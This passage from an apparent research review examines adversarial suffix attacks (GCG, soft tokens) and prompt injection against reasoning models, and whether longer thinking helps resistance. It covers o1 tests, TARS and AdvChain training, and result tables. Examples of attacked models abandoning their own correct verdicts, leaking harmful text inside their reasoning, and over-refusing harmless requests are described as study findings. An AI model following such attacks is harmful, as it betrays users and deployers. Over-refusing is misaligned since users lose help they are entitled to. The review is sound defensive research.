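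Much of this meaning came from words in the original sentence that remained after the search. In Llama-3-8B, deleting one of these words usually changed the final activation more than deleting an added token did. When Duan and colleagues banned the original words from the strings, performance dropped considerably. They also found that the activations for the gibberish and plain versions became much more similar as the model read the question. They take this as a sign that the question helps the model work out the intended word order, though some of the similarity may come from the question itself, which was the same in both cases.

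These experiments show that a string can look like noise and still convey a message, but not that jailbreak suffixes do. The search used in the experiments rewarded strings for conveying a message, and GCG doesn't.

### What a suffix might mean

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for meaning in jailbreak suffixes by adding them to harmless requests. Some suffixes gave the answers a recognisable style. One made them resemble basic programming, and another made them repeat phrases. Others had no effect that the researchers could identify. The two styles they studied most closely came from embeddings that the search could set freely and that correspond to no actual text, but they also found examples made of real tokens.

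They also compared the final activation for a request followed by a suffix with the activations for each part alone. With GCG suffixes, the combined activation correlated strongly with the suffix's own activation. With a row of exclamation marks as the suffix, the correlation was close to zero. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that strong suffixes dominate the last tokens before the reply. But a string can dominate an activation without meaning anything, so the styles are better evidence of meaning than the correlations are.

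Different searches seem to arrive at similar solutions. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the internal features activated by suffixes from different models. On average, two suffixes shared 36% of the features that either activated, while a suffix and random text shared 9%. The common features could reflect a shared message or just a shared way of disrupting refusal.

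### Do suffixes corrupt the input as glitch tokens do?

Glitch tokens corrupt the input to deliberation. The user writes about an icon library, but the model processes something closer to a game, so any judgement it makes starts from the wrong content. How glitch tokens produce unsafe replies is less certain. A model that answers a harmful request must have understood most of it. The glitch token may have obscured only the part that showed the request was harmful, or its abnormal activations may have interfered with refusal directly. Counting unsafe replies doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

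Little of this carries over to suffixes, because their tokens are mostly well learned and come after the request. If a suffix corrupts deliberation, it probably does so through what the whole string conveys. For example, a suffix that worked as a badly spelled claim that the request was fictional would corrupt deliberation by giving the model a false premise. If the suffix instead worked as an instruction to begin by agreeing, that would fit bypass better, because it would not disguise the harm in the request.

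Most of the meanings researchers have recognised so far concern the form of the reply. Zhao, Li and colleagues found styles of reply, and one of the strings that Zou and colleagues published contained an instruction to start with agreement. This favours bypass, although the sample is small and a style is easier to notice than a false premise. The main hint of corruption remains Qwen3-8B's movement towards answering requests in cipher.

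Duan and colleagues' translation method suggests a way to test this. An experimenter could have the model translate a suffix into plain language and then attack with the translation instead. If the attack still worked, the suffix's meaning would be enough to explain its effect, and a person could read the translation to see whether it was a false claim or an instruction. If the attack failed, either the translation missed something or the suffix worked through effects on the activations that plain language doesn't reproduce.

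## Longer thinking as a defence in o1 and open reasoning models

Most of the models in the suffix experiments answered immediately, while a reasoning model can write a chain of thought thousands of tokens long before it answers. The extra reasoning should help if an attack works by keeping the model from considering whether to comply, but much less if the model already concludes that it should refuse and then complies anyway.

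### OpenAI's tests on o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran the first large test of longer thinking as a defence. They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, and varied how much reasoning they requested. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

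Many of the tests used mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a marked block of text that the model was told to ignore, followed by the problem. The attacker could write anything inside the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. These goals are harmless, but they make it easy to tell whether the attack worked. In another test, the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make the model output the word "COMPROMISED".

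On these unambiguous tasks, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Adding examples made it stronger, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. For attacks that planted instructions in web content, the success rate reached zero in most settings.

The decline wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by 7, a little more reasoning at first made the attack succeed more often. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some reasoning just to carry out the attacker's instruction. An attack can therefore fail at low effort because the model is too weak to follow the instruction, not because it resisted.

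### Requests that may or may not break the rules

Results were mixed for requests to misuse the model. Zaremba and colleagues had a second language model rewrite such requests until one worked. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long o1 reasoned.

They blame the grading more than the reasoning. Rewriting a request often removed its harmful intent, so answering it no longer broke OpenAI's policy, but the automated grader still compared the answer with the original request. The grader also marked an answer about how people had plagiarised academic work in the past as a violation, although it contained nothing illegal. More reasoning can't fix a mismatch between the grader and the policy.

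Two other tests support this explanation. Longer reasoning improved the models' scores almost steadily against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, applied to 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies. It also helped against 40 human testers, who attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. Expert human judges decided whether the answers broke the rules. At each level, the testers continued until they had 20 successful prompts, which the team then tried on the other levels.

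| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts made for other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences among the middle three are probably noise. Longer reasoning made the attacks harder but didn't stop them, since a determined person still succeeded after about 23 attempts on average.

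### Soft tokens

The test that most resembles an adversarial suffix used soft tokens, which are embeddings whose numbers the attacker can choose freely. Ordinary tokens are limited to a fixed set of embeddings, so a soft token usually corresponds to no text.

This makes soft tokens more powerful than a real suffix. GCG has to swap whole tokens, but a search for soft tokens can follow the gradient directly in small steps. Every string of real tokens is also a possible string of soft tokens, so a model that resisted every string of five soft tokens would resist every five-token suffix. Ordinary users can't enter soft tokens, because they can only send the model text.

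Zaremba and colleagues placed the soft tokens in the block that the model was supposed to ignore. They took chains of thought that the model had written for a set of training problems and tuned the soft tokens to maximise

log *p*(chain of thought, then attacker's answer | prompt with soft tokens)

They then tested the tuned tokens on new problems. The search often made the soft tokens' vectors more than 1,000 times as long as normal embeddings, so the team also ran a version that kept the vectors at the average length of real embeddings.

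More reasoning helped against soft tokens on almost every task. It helped least when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy, such as making the model answer 42 to a competition problem. But a handful of unrestricted soft tokens succeeded almost every time, and length-limited ones still worked well at the longest reasoning tested if the attacker used enough of them.

In one successful attack with a single unrestricted soft token, the model had to find the smallest positive integer *b* for which *x*² + *bx* + 2008 factors into two terms with integer coefficients. The model listed the factor pairs of 2008, found that 8 and 251 have the smallest sum, and concluded that *b* is 259. It then noted that it should ignore the marked block and repeated 259, but gave 42 as its final answer.

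The example shows that an attack can make o1 give an answer that contradicts its own correct written verdict, which looks like a clear case of bypass. It doesn't show that attacks usually work this way, because the search specifically rewarded the combination of the model's usual reasoning and the attacker's answer. If the search had rewarded only the wrong answer, disrupting the reasoning might have been an easier way to produce it.

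A length-limited soft token had a different effect. The model tried to quote the block and gave several different fragments, including "ournemouth" and "arrollo", much as models misread glitch tokens. It still multiplied 86 by 72 correctly, perhaps because it didn't need the block to solve the problem.

### Do attacks work by shortening the reasoning?

An attack could defeat a reasoning model by making it skip the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues compared how much the models reasoned with and without each attack and usually found little change. Length-limited soft tokens sometimes made the models reason for longer. So most of these attacks didn't succeed by preventing written reasoning, though a model may write a long chain of thought without considering the relevant rule.

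The team deliberately shortened the models' reasoning, which made o1-mini considerably easier to attack and o1-preview somewhat easier. Developers can at least detect such an attack by monitoring for unusually short reasoning.

At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned most than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult prompts might also cause both the long reasoning and the failure. Requesting more reasoning still helps on average, but a long chain of thought doesn't mean that a particular answer is safe.

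### What longer reasoning depends on

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model needs to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data.
2. Rules exist that specify what it should do.
3. It knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to the case in front of it, including unfamiliar cases.

They say that their work addresses only the fourth condition and does not fully solve even that one. The mathematics tests met the other three because the prompt marked the untrusted text and stated the rule about it.

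A suffix attack on a harmful request is harder to resist in this respect, because the suffix is part of the user's own message and nothing marks it as untrusted. The rule against answering usually comes from training and can be vague. A model could apply its rules perfectly and still fail if it treated the suffix as a legitimate instruction. Longer reasoning may therefore work less well against suffixes than it does on marked blocks.

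### Open models with a fixed budget

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, they inserted a marker that ended the reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If it tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

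The effect depended on the task:

- **Injected instructions.** The model had to carry out a task on a document that also contained an unrelated question, such as what a book is made of. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ignored the question about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest.
- **Attempts to extract a secret.** The model had to protect a password in its instructions. QwQ-32B succeeded about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest.
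- **Harmful requests.** Refusal rates hardly changed with the budget. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests throughout.

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to explicit instructions. In the first two tasks, the prompt stated which instructions to follow or what to keep secret, and longer reasoning gave the model time to notice and apply these rules. Part of the improvement may simply arise because stopping a model after 100 tokens can interrupt its reasoning before it reaches a conclusion.

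For harmful requests, the prompt contained no rule, so the models had to rely on their training. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning didn't help because many of the requests are ambiguous. Another possibility is that the models usually decided whether to comply within the first 100 tokens. None of the requests included a jailbreak, so the result doesn't show whether longer reasoning would help a model that a suffix had pushed towards compliance.

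### When the attacker can read the reasoning

When Wu and colleagues also counted failures in the reasoning itself, the trend reversed. In the test with injected instructions, R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning contained nothing the attacker wanted in about 90% of cases with the smallest budget, but in below 20% with the largest. For harmful requests, the models' scores dropped by 20 to 40%.

They explain this with a simple probability argument. Suppose every token of the reasoning has at least a probability *p* of revealing something it shouldn't, whatever came before. The chance that one token is safe is then at most 1 − *p*, and the chance that *L* tokens in a row are safe is at most (1 − *p*)^*L*. The chance of at least one unsafe token is therefore at least

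1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* is 0.0001, the chance of at least one unsafe token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice the risk varies from step to step, and it could fall to zero once the reasoning reaches a refusal. But adding text can never lower the chance that an unsafe token appears somewhere in it, because the earlier tokens remain.

This doesn't contradict the finding that longer reasoning protects the answer, because the calculation and the scores cover the reasoning text, not the final reply. A model might write down the answer to the injected question, conclude that it should ignore the question, and give a correct final answer. That counts as a failure by this measure, even though the model's deliberation worked.

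How much such a failure matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues consider it a minor problem for injected instructions, where the attacker usually wants to change the final answer. But if visible reasoning contains a password or dangerous instructions, they have leaked even if the model goes on to refuse. Reasoning can also cause harm directly if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulated test of this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in every case with a budget of 100 tokens, but in about 87% of cases with 8,000.

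### Models that reason in hidden vectors

The experiments on o1 and open models can't show whether the benefit comes from the written steps or just from the extra computation. Latent reasoning models are a useful comparison because they do their intermediate work in a short series of vectors, typically about ten, instead of in words. This is faster, but it gives the model fewer steps to correct itself.

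Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, used GCG to attack such models on mathematics problems. They put three or five tokens before each question and searched for tokens that would produce a particular wrong answer. Because these tokens come first, they can change how the model processes the question, which a suffix can't do.

Models that reasoned in words resisted much better than latent reasoning models. Five added tokens cut the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on one set of problems from 40.7% to 25.3%, and that of CODI, a latent reasoning model built from it, from 56.0% to 3.9%. The other four text-only latent models ended with accuracy between 0.2% and 4.2%.

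Chen and colleagues then swapped the reasoning between attacked and unattacked runs, which for the latent models is a form of activation patching. The table shows the accuracy of four models for each combination. Qwen3-0.6B reasons in words, and the other three are latent models, which reason in hidden vectors.

| Model | Original question, original reasoning | Original question, attacked reasoning | Attacked question, attacked reasoning | Attacked question, original reasoning |
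|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.7% | 35.3% | 32.3% | 70.3% |
| CoLaR | 27.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 25.3% |
| CODI | 56.0% | 33.0% | 2.7% | 25.7% |
| RoT | 24.3% | 23.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

In Qwen3-0.6B, the attack worked almost entirely through the reasoning. Restoring the original reasoning returned accuracy to normal even with the attacking tokens still in the prompt. This is corruption, since the attack falsified the reasoning that determined the answer. CoLaR shows the same pattern. In RoT, by contrast, the answers hardly depended on the reasoning and the attack changed them by another route, which fits bypass. CODI falls between the two.

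The same kind of attack can therefore corrupt deliberation in one model and bypass it in another, depending on how closely each model's answers follow its reasoning. If they follow it closely, the reasoning is harder to bypass, but damage to it then affects the answer.

Some of the numbers added in the attacks on CODI may have disrupted its reasoning by entering its hidden calculations. Numbers appeared in 70% of the successful prefixes for CODI but in only 0.9% of those for Llama. When Chen and colleagues banned numbers from the prefixes, the attacks lowered CODI's accuracy only to 26%, compared with 7.8% without the ban.

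Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning is more robust because a longer chain gives the model a chance to reconsider an early mistake. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't count how often models corrected themselves. The attack may also have been weaker against written reasoning, since it is hard to steer an answer that comes after a long passage of text. In the three models that also processed images, replacing the hidden vectors with zeros barely changed most results. Those models were vulnerable partly because they made little use of their hidden reasoning. The tests also concerned wrong answers, not refusal.

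### More computation without more words

Looped models give a more direct test of computation without written steps. They pass their activations through the same block of layers several times, and the user can choose the number of passes, or loops.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* that extra loops matter more for refusal than for recognising harm. Cutting the number of loops in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four to two preserved 89% of its accuracy on mathematics problems but raised the share of harmful requests it helped with from 3.8% to 20.5%. A probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well after one loop (0.967) as after four (0.986), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

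The later loops seem to turn the detection of harm into refusal. After one loop, the model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.486 with the direction after four. When Azizi and colleagues added the four-loop direction to the one-loop model, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91%, though refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 49% to 69%. Stopping early therefore resembles the form of bypass in which the model detects harm but doesn't refuse, although no attacker is involved and more computation fixes the problem.

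More loops don't reliably protect a model against attacks. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) attacked two Ouro models with GCG and two methods that search for readable prompts. Extra loops made the models safer on plain harmful requests but sometimes made the attacks more successful. After standard safety training, for example, Ouro-1.4B resisted attacks well with two loops but much less well with three or four. Without that training, GCG attacks aimed at the number of loops in use succeeded 74% of the time on average, and those aimed at a different number still succeeded 55% of the time.

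The extra computation can apparently strengthen an attack's effect as well as the model's refusal. This makes it more likely that o1's written steps contribute to its improvement beyond the computation they add. But the Ouro models are far smaller than o1 and were trained differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Newer models

Results for newer reasoning models are mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gives examples in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b complied with a harmful request at low reasoning effort, but at higher effort examined the request's purpose more closely and refused. However, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found in tests on GPT-5-mini that more reasoning effort alone didn't reliably improve resistance to a jailbreak designed for reasoning models.

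Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent also show no clear benefit from reasoning. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures from the company's May 2026 system card. With reasoning on and no additional safeguards, 31.5% of attempts to plant instructions succeeded. The safeguards reduced this to 0.5%, and turning reasoning off with the safeguards still on reduced it to zero. The safeguards clearly provided most of the protection, and the difference between 0.5% and zero is too small to show that reasoning did harm.

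The benefit of longer reasoning may depend more on the attacker's access to the model than on the model's age. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* notes that this benefit fades when attackers can use images or the model's gradients, and GCG relies on gradients to find its suffixes.

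## Suffixes aimed at the reasoning block

A gradient search such as GCG is harder to run against a reasoning model than against one that answers immediately. When a model answers immediately, the agreeable opening that the search optimizes for comes right after the template tokens, so it is easy to measure whether a token swap made that opening more likely. A reasoning model first writes hundreds of tokens that vary from run to run. The suffix can still affect the answer directly through attention, but much of its influence has to pass through this reasoning.

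In symbols, the probability of a particular answer is

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(*c* | prompt) × *p*(answer | prompt, *c*)

where the sum runs over every chain of thought *c* that the model could write. There are far too many to add up. The search could sample a few, but each token swap changes which chains the model tends to write, so it would need new samples every time.

An attack could instead fix one chain and search for a suffix that makes the model write that chain and then the harmful answer, much as Zaremba and colleagues did with soft tokens on mathematics problems. But it is hard to make a model reproduce a fixed chain exactly. Even if a suffix gave each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the model would write that exact chain less than once in 10⁴⁵ runs, and the suffix might not work with the other chains the model wrote.

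Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, judged it infeasible to search for a suffix that targets the answer, because the reasoning before it can exceed 1,000 tokens. They instead aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning block, to make the model begin a harmful reply where it would normally start reasoning. The attack is therefore designed to bypass written deliberation.

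### A small model trained to reason about safety

They attacked a model trained with their own method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). They started from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that answers without reasoning, and first fine-tuned it to produce chains of thought. The training data came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which generated four chains of thought with answers for each of 1,000 harmful requests. The team used about 3,600 of these. They kept this stage short and accepted some unsafe examples so that the model would produce varied reasoning that reinforcement learning could then improve.

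Kim and colleagues used 2,000 requests for the reinforcement learning, some harmful, some ordinary and some harmless but alarmingly worded. They included the harmless ones because a model can easily score well on harmful requests by refusing everything. When they trained on harmful requests alone, the model's reasoning got shorter and it refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football.

For a harmful request, the reward is

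reward = *f* × *s*

where *f* is 1 if the reply contains the markers that open and close the reasoning, in the right order, and 0 if it doesn't. The safety score *s* comes from a moderation tool that rates the answer for several kinds of harm, such as violence and harassment. If the highest rating is below 0.1, *s* is 1, and otherwise it is 1 minus that rating. An answer with a highest rating of 0.3 earns 0.7, while a perfect refusal without the closing marker earns nothing. For harmless requests, a score for how well the answer completes the task replaces *s*.

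The reward doesn't grade what the reasoning contains. Nor does the model receive written rules to apply, as it would in deliberative alignment.

Kim and colleagues trained several other models from the same starting point, with the same requests and similar amounts of computation. One learned only by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers. Another went through reinforcement learning but wrote no reasoning. Across four attacks, TARS had the best average balance between resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

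### What the suffixes did to the reasoning

The table shows how often the TARS model and the imitation-trained model closed their reasoning under attack, and how often the answer was safe when they did. PAIR, which rewrites the request in readable language, serves as a comparison.

| Attack and model | Runs that closed the reasoning | Safe answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, TARS | 68.65% | 92.79% |
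| GCG, imitation-trained | 91.85% | 82.73% |
| PAIR, TARS | 99.89% | 94.45% |
| PAIR, imitation-trained | 94.79% | 72.97% |

The suffixes often disrupted the format of TARS's replies, which PAIR almost never did. When the reasoning stayed open under GCG, TARS's output was safe in 83.82% of runs and the imitation-trained model's in 78.90%. Across both kinds of run, about 90% of TARS's replies were safe, compared with 82% for the other model.

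TARS didn't close its reasoning in a third of runs, and those runs accounted for about half of the successful attacks on it. For the imitation-trained model, about 90% of successful attacks came from runs in which it closed its reasoning. But even when the block is closed, the model may not have weighed the request, because the text inside may not be reasoning at all.

Kim and colleagues describe three abnormal patterns in TARS's replies to GCG. In one, the model wrote a harmful reply in place of its reasoning, closed the reasoning block, and then refused. The suffix bypassed written deliberation but didn't control the answer. The harmful text may itself have triggered the refusal, as in the *Any-Depth Alignment* experiments, where models refused once template tokens followed part of a harmful answer. Training may also have taught the model to refuse harmful requests after the closing marker,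 whatever the reasoning contained, because the reward depended only on the answer.

This counts as a safe reply because the classifier examined only the text after the closing marker, although anyone who can read the reasoning still gets the harmful text.

In another pattern, TARS began with the agreeable opening that GCG had optimised the suffix to produce, then called the request illegal and refused, without closing the reasoning block. The suffix delayed TARS's deliberation but didn't prevent it. By contrast, the older models in which Qi and colleagues found shallow safety training usually continued a harmful answer once it had begun.

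In the remaining pattern, the model never closes its reasoning block. In the published example, it writes two short paragraphs in which it recognises the request as dangerous and declines, then stops without the closing marker. The suffix disrupted the format but didn't change the model's decision to refuse, so this is neither bypass nor corruption. This may also help explain why TARS left its reasoning open so often, since a model that has already refused inside the block has little left to add.

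All three patterns come from failed attacks. A successful bypass would probably produce a harmful reply in place of the reasoning, then a harmful answer. Corruption would produce an argument that wrongly concludes the request is acceptable, and none of the three patterns contains one. The absence of such an argument is only weak evidence for bypass, because the search rewarded suffixes that replaced the reasoning with a reply.

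Some of the protection may come simply from having a reasoning block. Under GCG, the imitation-trained model was safer than the model trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning, but under PAIR it was less safe. Kim and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model can still give a safe answer after the suffix has spoiled its reasoning, whereas a model without reasoning produces only one response. The block can therefore protect against an attack on the first words even if the model does no useful thinking there.

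Training to reason also seems to have changed how the model processes a prompt before it writes anything. In a two-dimensional plot of activations, GCG prompts were farther from harmless but alarming prompts for TARS than for the other models. But only the GCG prompts contained gibberish, so the separation may reflect the suffix rather than the harm.

These results come from one very small model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search could do better. Results from a much larger reasoning model also suggest that such models can resist these attacks but are not immune to them. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran gradient searches directly against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They succeeded on about 4% of standard harmful requests and 12% of harmful coding requests, far less often than against two small models.

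### A test in which reasoning models did worse

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. One of its 35 tests used adversarial suffixes, and the table shows how often that test succeeded.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Success on ordinary model | Success on reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
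| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | QwQ-32B | 0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B | 23.1% | 0% |

Across all 35 tests, the reasoning models were slightly less vulnerable on average, at 42.5% compared with 45.5%. The suffix result is an exception to this trend, except in the Llama pair.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B tried to make sense of the whole prompt, including the suffix, while the ordinary models ignored the suffix. If so, the reasoning models found some meaning in the gibberish. It could have been a false premise, which would be corruption, or just an instruction to start answering, which would be bypass. The chains of thought might show which it was, but Krishna and colleagues don't analyse them, so their explanation remains a guess.

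The test was small. The percentages are consistent with 78 attempts per model, possibly 26 prompts with three replies each. Some prompts may also have shared a suffix, in which case the 78 attempts provide less evidence than 78 independent ones would.

It also seems to have used ready-made suffixes. garak, the testing toolkit that Krishna and colleagues used, includes a GCG test that draws on stored prompts instead of searching for new ones. Such a test measures whether old suffixes transfer to a new model. A score of 0% doesn't mean a suffix made for that model would fail, and it could even reflect training against well-known suffixes.

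The pairs are also poorly matched. Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming, while QwQ-32B is a general reasoning model. The two Llama models differ in size, and Nvidia trained the reasoning version while Meta trained the ordinary one. The DeepSeek models are the same size, but their training could still differ in ways that affect safety. Any of these differences could have changed the result independently of reasoning.

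An unrelated experiment shows that comparing separately trained reasoning and chat models can be misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined whether reasoning makes models worse at a conversational quality it calls warm restraint. Comparing separately trained models suggested that reasoning made them much worse. But when the experimenters switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, none was significantly worse with reasoning on, and three were significantly better.

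The TARS experiments avoid much of this problem because the models shared a starting point and the team ran GCG against each one. These experiments are better evidence about the effect of training a model to reason, although Krishna and colleagues tested much larger models.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Many recent models let the user switch reasoning off, so researchers can compare the same weights with and without it. However, *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models often keep some of their reasoning behaviour when it is switched off, so these comparisons may understate the effect of reasoning.

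Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly readable jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they generated 32 replies with thinking and 32 without, and checked whether most replies in each set were refusals. Thinking left this result unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

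Where the outcome changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both kinds, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Thinking seems to have affected how readily these models comply more than it affected how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

TARS, by contrast, did better on both measures than the version trained without reasoning. It was trained specifically to reason about safety, with a reward that penalised needless refusals as well as harmful answers. The benefit may depend on that training, but Ri and colleagues tested several methods that train models to reason about safety, and most reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other.

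*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking modes in ten open models. It counted a reply as unsafe if either the answer or the reasoning contained harmful content, which puts the thinking mode at a disadvantage. For four models, it also reported results for the answers alone. The table shows the share of unsafe replies on a standard set of harmful requests that includes many jailbreaks.

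| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, answer or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Much of the apparent harm from thinking, but not all of it, comes from counting unsafe reasoning as part of the reply. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's unsafe replies roughly tripled when the reasoning was scored along with the answer, and nearly doubled when only the answer was scored. Thinking made GLM-4.5-Air safer on both measures. The gpt-oss models also tended to resist jailbreaks better with thinking, so the effect seems to vary by model family.

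Neither study searched for new suffixes against its models. Ri and colleagues used no suffixes. They say it is unclear whether longer thinking helps a model resist attacks or whether attacks steer the thinking from its start. Li and colleagues included ready-made GCG prompts among the 56 jailbreak techniques they tested, and found them among the most effective against recent models, whether or not the models reasoned.

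They also tried appending readable text to the request, written to resemble the start of a compliant chain of thought. Across all 32 models in their study, this raised the average rate of unsafe replies by only 5.0 percentage points without thinking and 2.8 with thinking. Imitating compliant reasoning in the user's message therefore does little to make a model reason that way.

Thinking doesn't necessarily help a model notice an attack either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested how well several commercial models identify attack prompts, and every model did better with thinking off. The test allowed only a little reasoning, and classifying someone else's prompt is a different task from resisting an attack. Still, the result makes it less likely that a few hundred words of reasoning are enough to expose a suspicious prompt.

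### Training models to recover from faulty reasoning

If a suffix can replace or distort the beginning of a chain of thought, the model needs to be able to recover. TARS sometimes recovered after an agreeable opening, without training on examples of recovery. *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models specifically to recover.

They argue that standard safety training leaves models unable to correct themselves because its examples contain only flawless reasoning. A small error can then grow from step to step, which they call the snowball effect. To measure it, they took chains of thought from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and a safety-trained version of it, and had GPT-4o rate each step from 1 (safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). When the reasoning started safely but the answer was harmful, the average rating began below 1.5 and often exceeded 4 by the last steps.

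These cases fit corruption, since the reasoning went wrong and the answer followed it. But Zhu and colleagues selected chains that started safely and ended in a harmful answer, so some rise was almost inevitable. The gradual rise in the average also doesn't show that individual chains drifted. The average would still rise smoothly if each chain jumped from safe to harmful at a different step.

The training set contains 1,000 examples. In 800 of them, the model starts to reason safely about a harmful request, drifts towards helping, then corrects itself and refuses. In the other 200, it starts to treat a harmless request as suspicious, then corrects itself and helps. A stronger model wrote the errors and corrections into existing chains of thought.

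The table compares this training with STAR-1, which uses the same number of examples but only flawless reasoning. In the hijacking test, the model had to continue a supplied chain of thought that had already turned from refusal towards compliance.

| Model and training | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Harmful answers after hijacking | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, original | 45.4% | 74.7% | 16.8% |
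| DeepSeek-R1-7B, STAR-1 | 28.1% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AdvChain | 9.3% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 79.1% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, STAR-1 | 37.2% | 12.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, AdvChain | 17.4% | 8.7% | 12.5% |

AdvChain made both models much safer against these jailbreaks than STAR-1 did, and they wrongly refused far fewer requests. Their scores on mathematics and programming tests stayed within about two points of the originals. When Zhu and colleagues varied the mix of examples, more corrected temptations made the models safer and more corrected hesitations reduced wrong refusals, so each type seems to work as intended.

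The hijacking result is less surprising than it looks, because the test used a stronger model to insert a turn towards compliance into safe reasoning, and the team made the training examples in almost the same way. The improvement against ordinary jailbreaks is better evidence that the training generalises, because nobody inserted an error into the reasoning in those tests.

Zhu and colleagues didn't run a suffix search against the trained models. The benefit of the training may not carry over to suffixes, since Qi and colleagues' recovery training worked far better against supplied openings than against suffixes. A suffix stays in the prompt and can influence every later step of the reasoning, including the step where the model should notice its mistake.

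## Where a reasoning model decides to refuse, and where the decision is lost

A reasoning model could decide whether to refuse before its chain of thought begins, during it, or as it moves from the chain to the answer. A suffix could interfere at any of these points, but it has little effect on refusal at points where the model isn't making that decision.

Most experiments that trace the decision to refuse used plain harmful requests, readable jailbreaks or ordinary user pressure, not gibberish suffixes. They show where refusal is fragile, which is only indirect evidence of where a suffix acts.

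### One request, several chains of thought

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the chain of thought affects refusal in four open models. Two DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-8B are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model. OpenAI trained the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, to reason about written safety rules.

The main set contained 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, and the team added 500 more borderline prompts for this test. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Another language model, which saw only the prompt and the answer, scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help.

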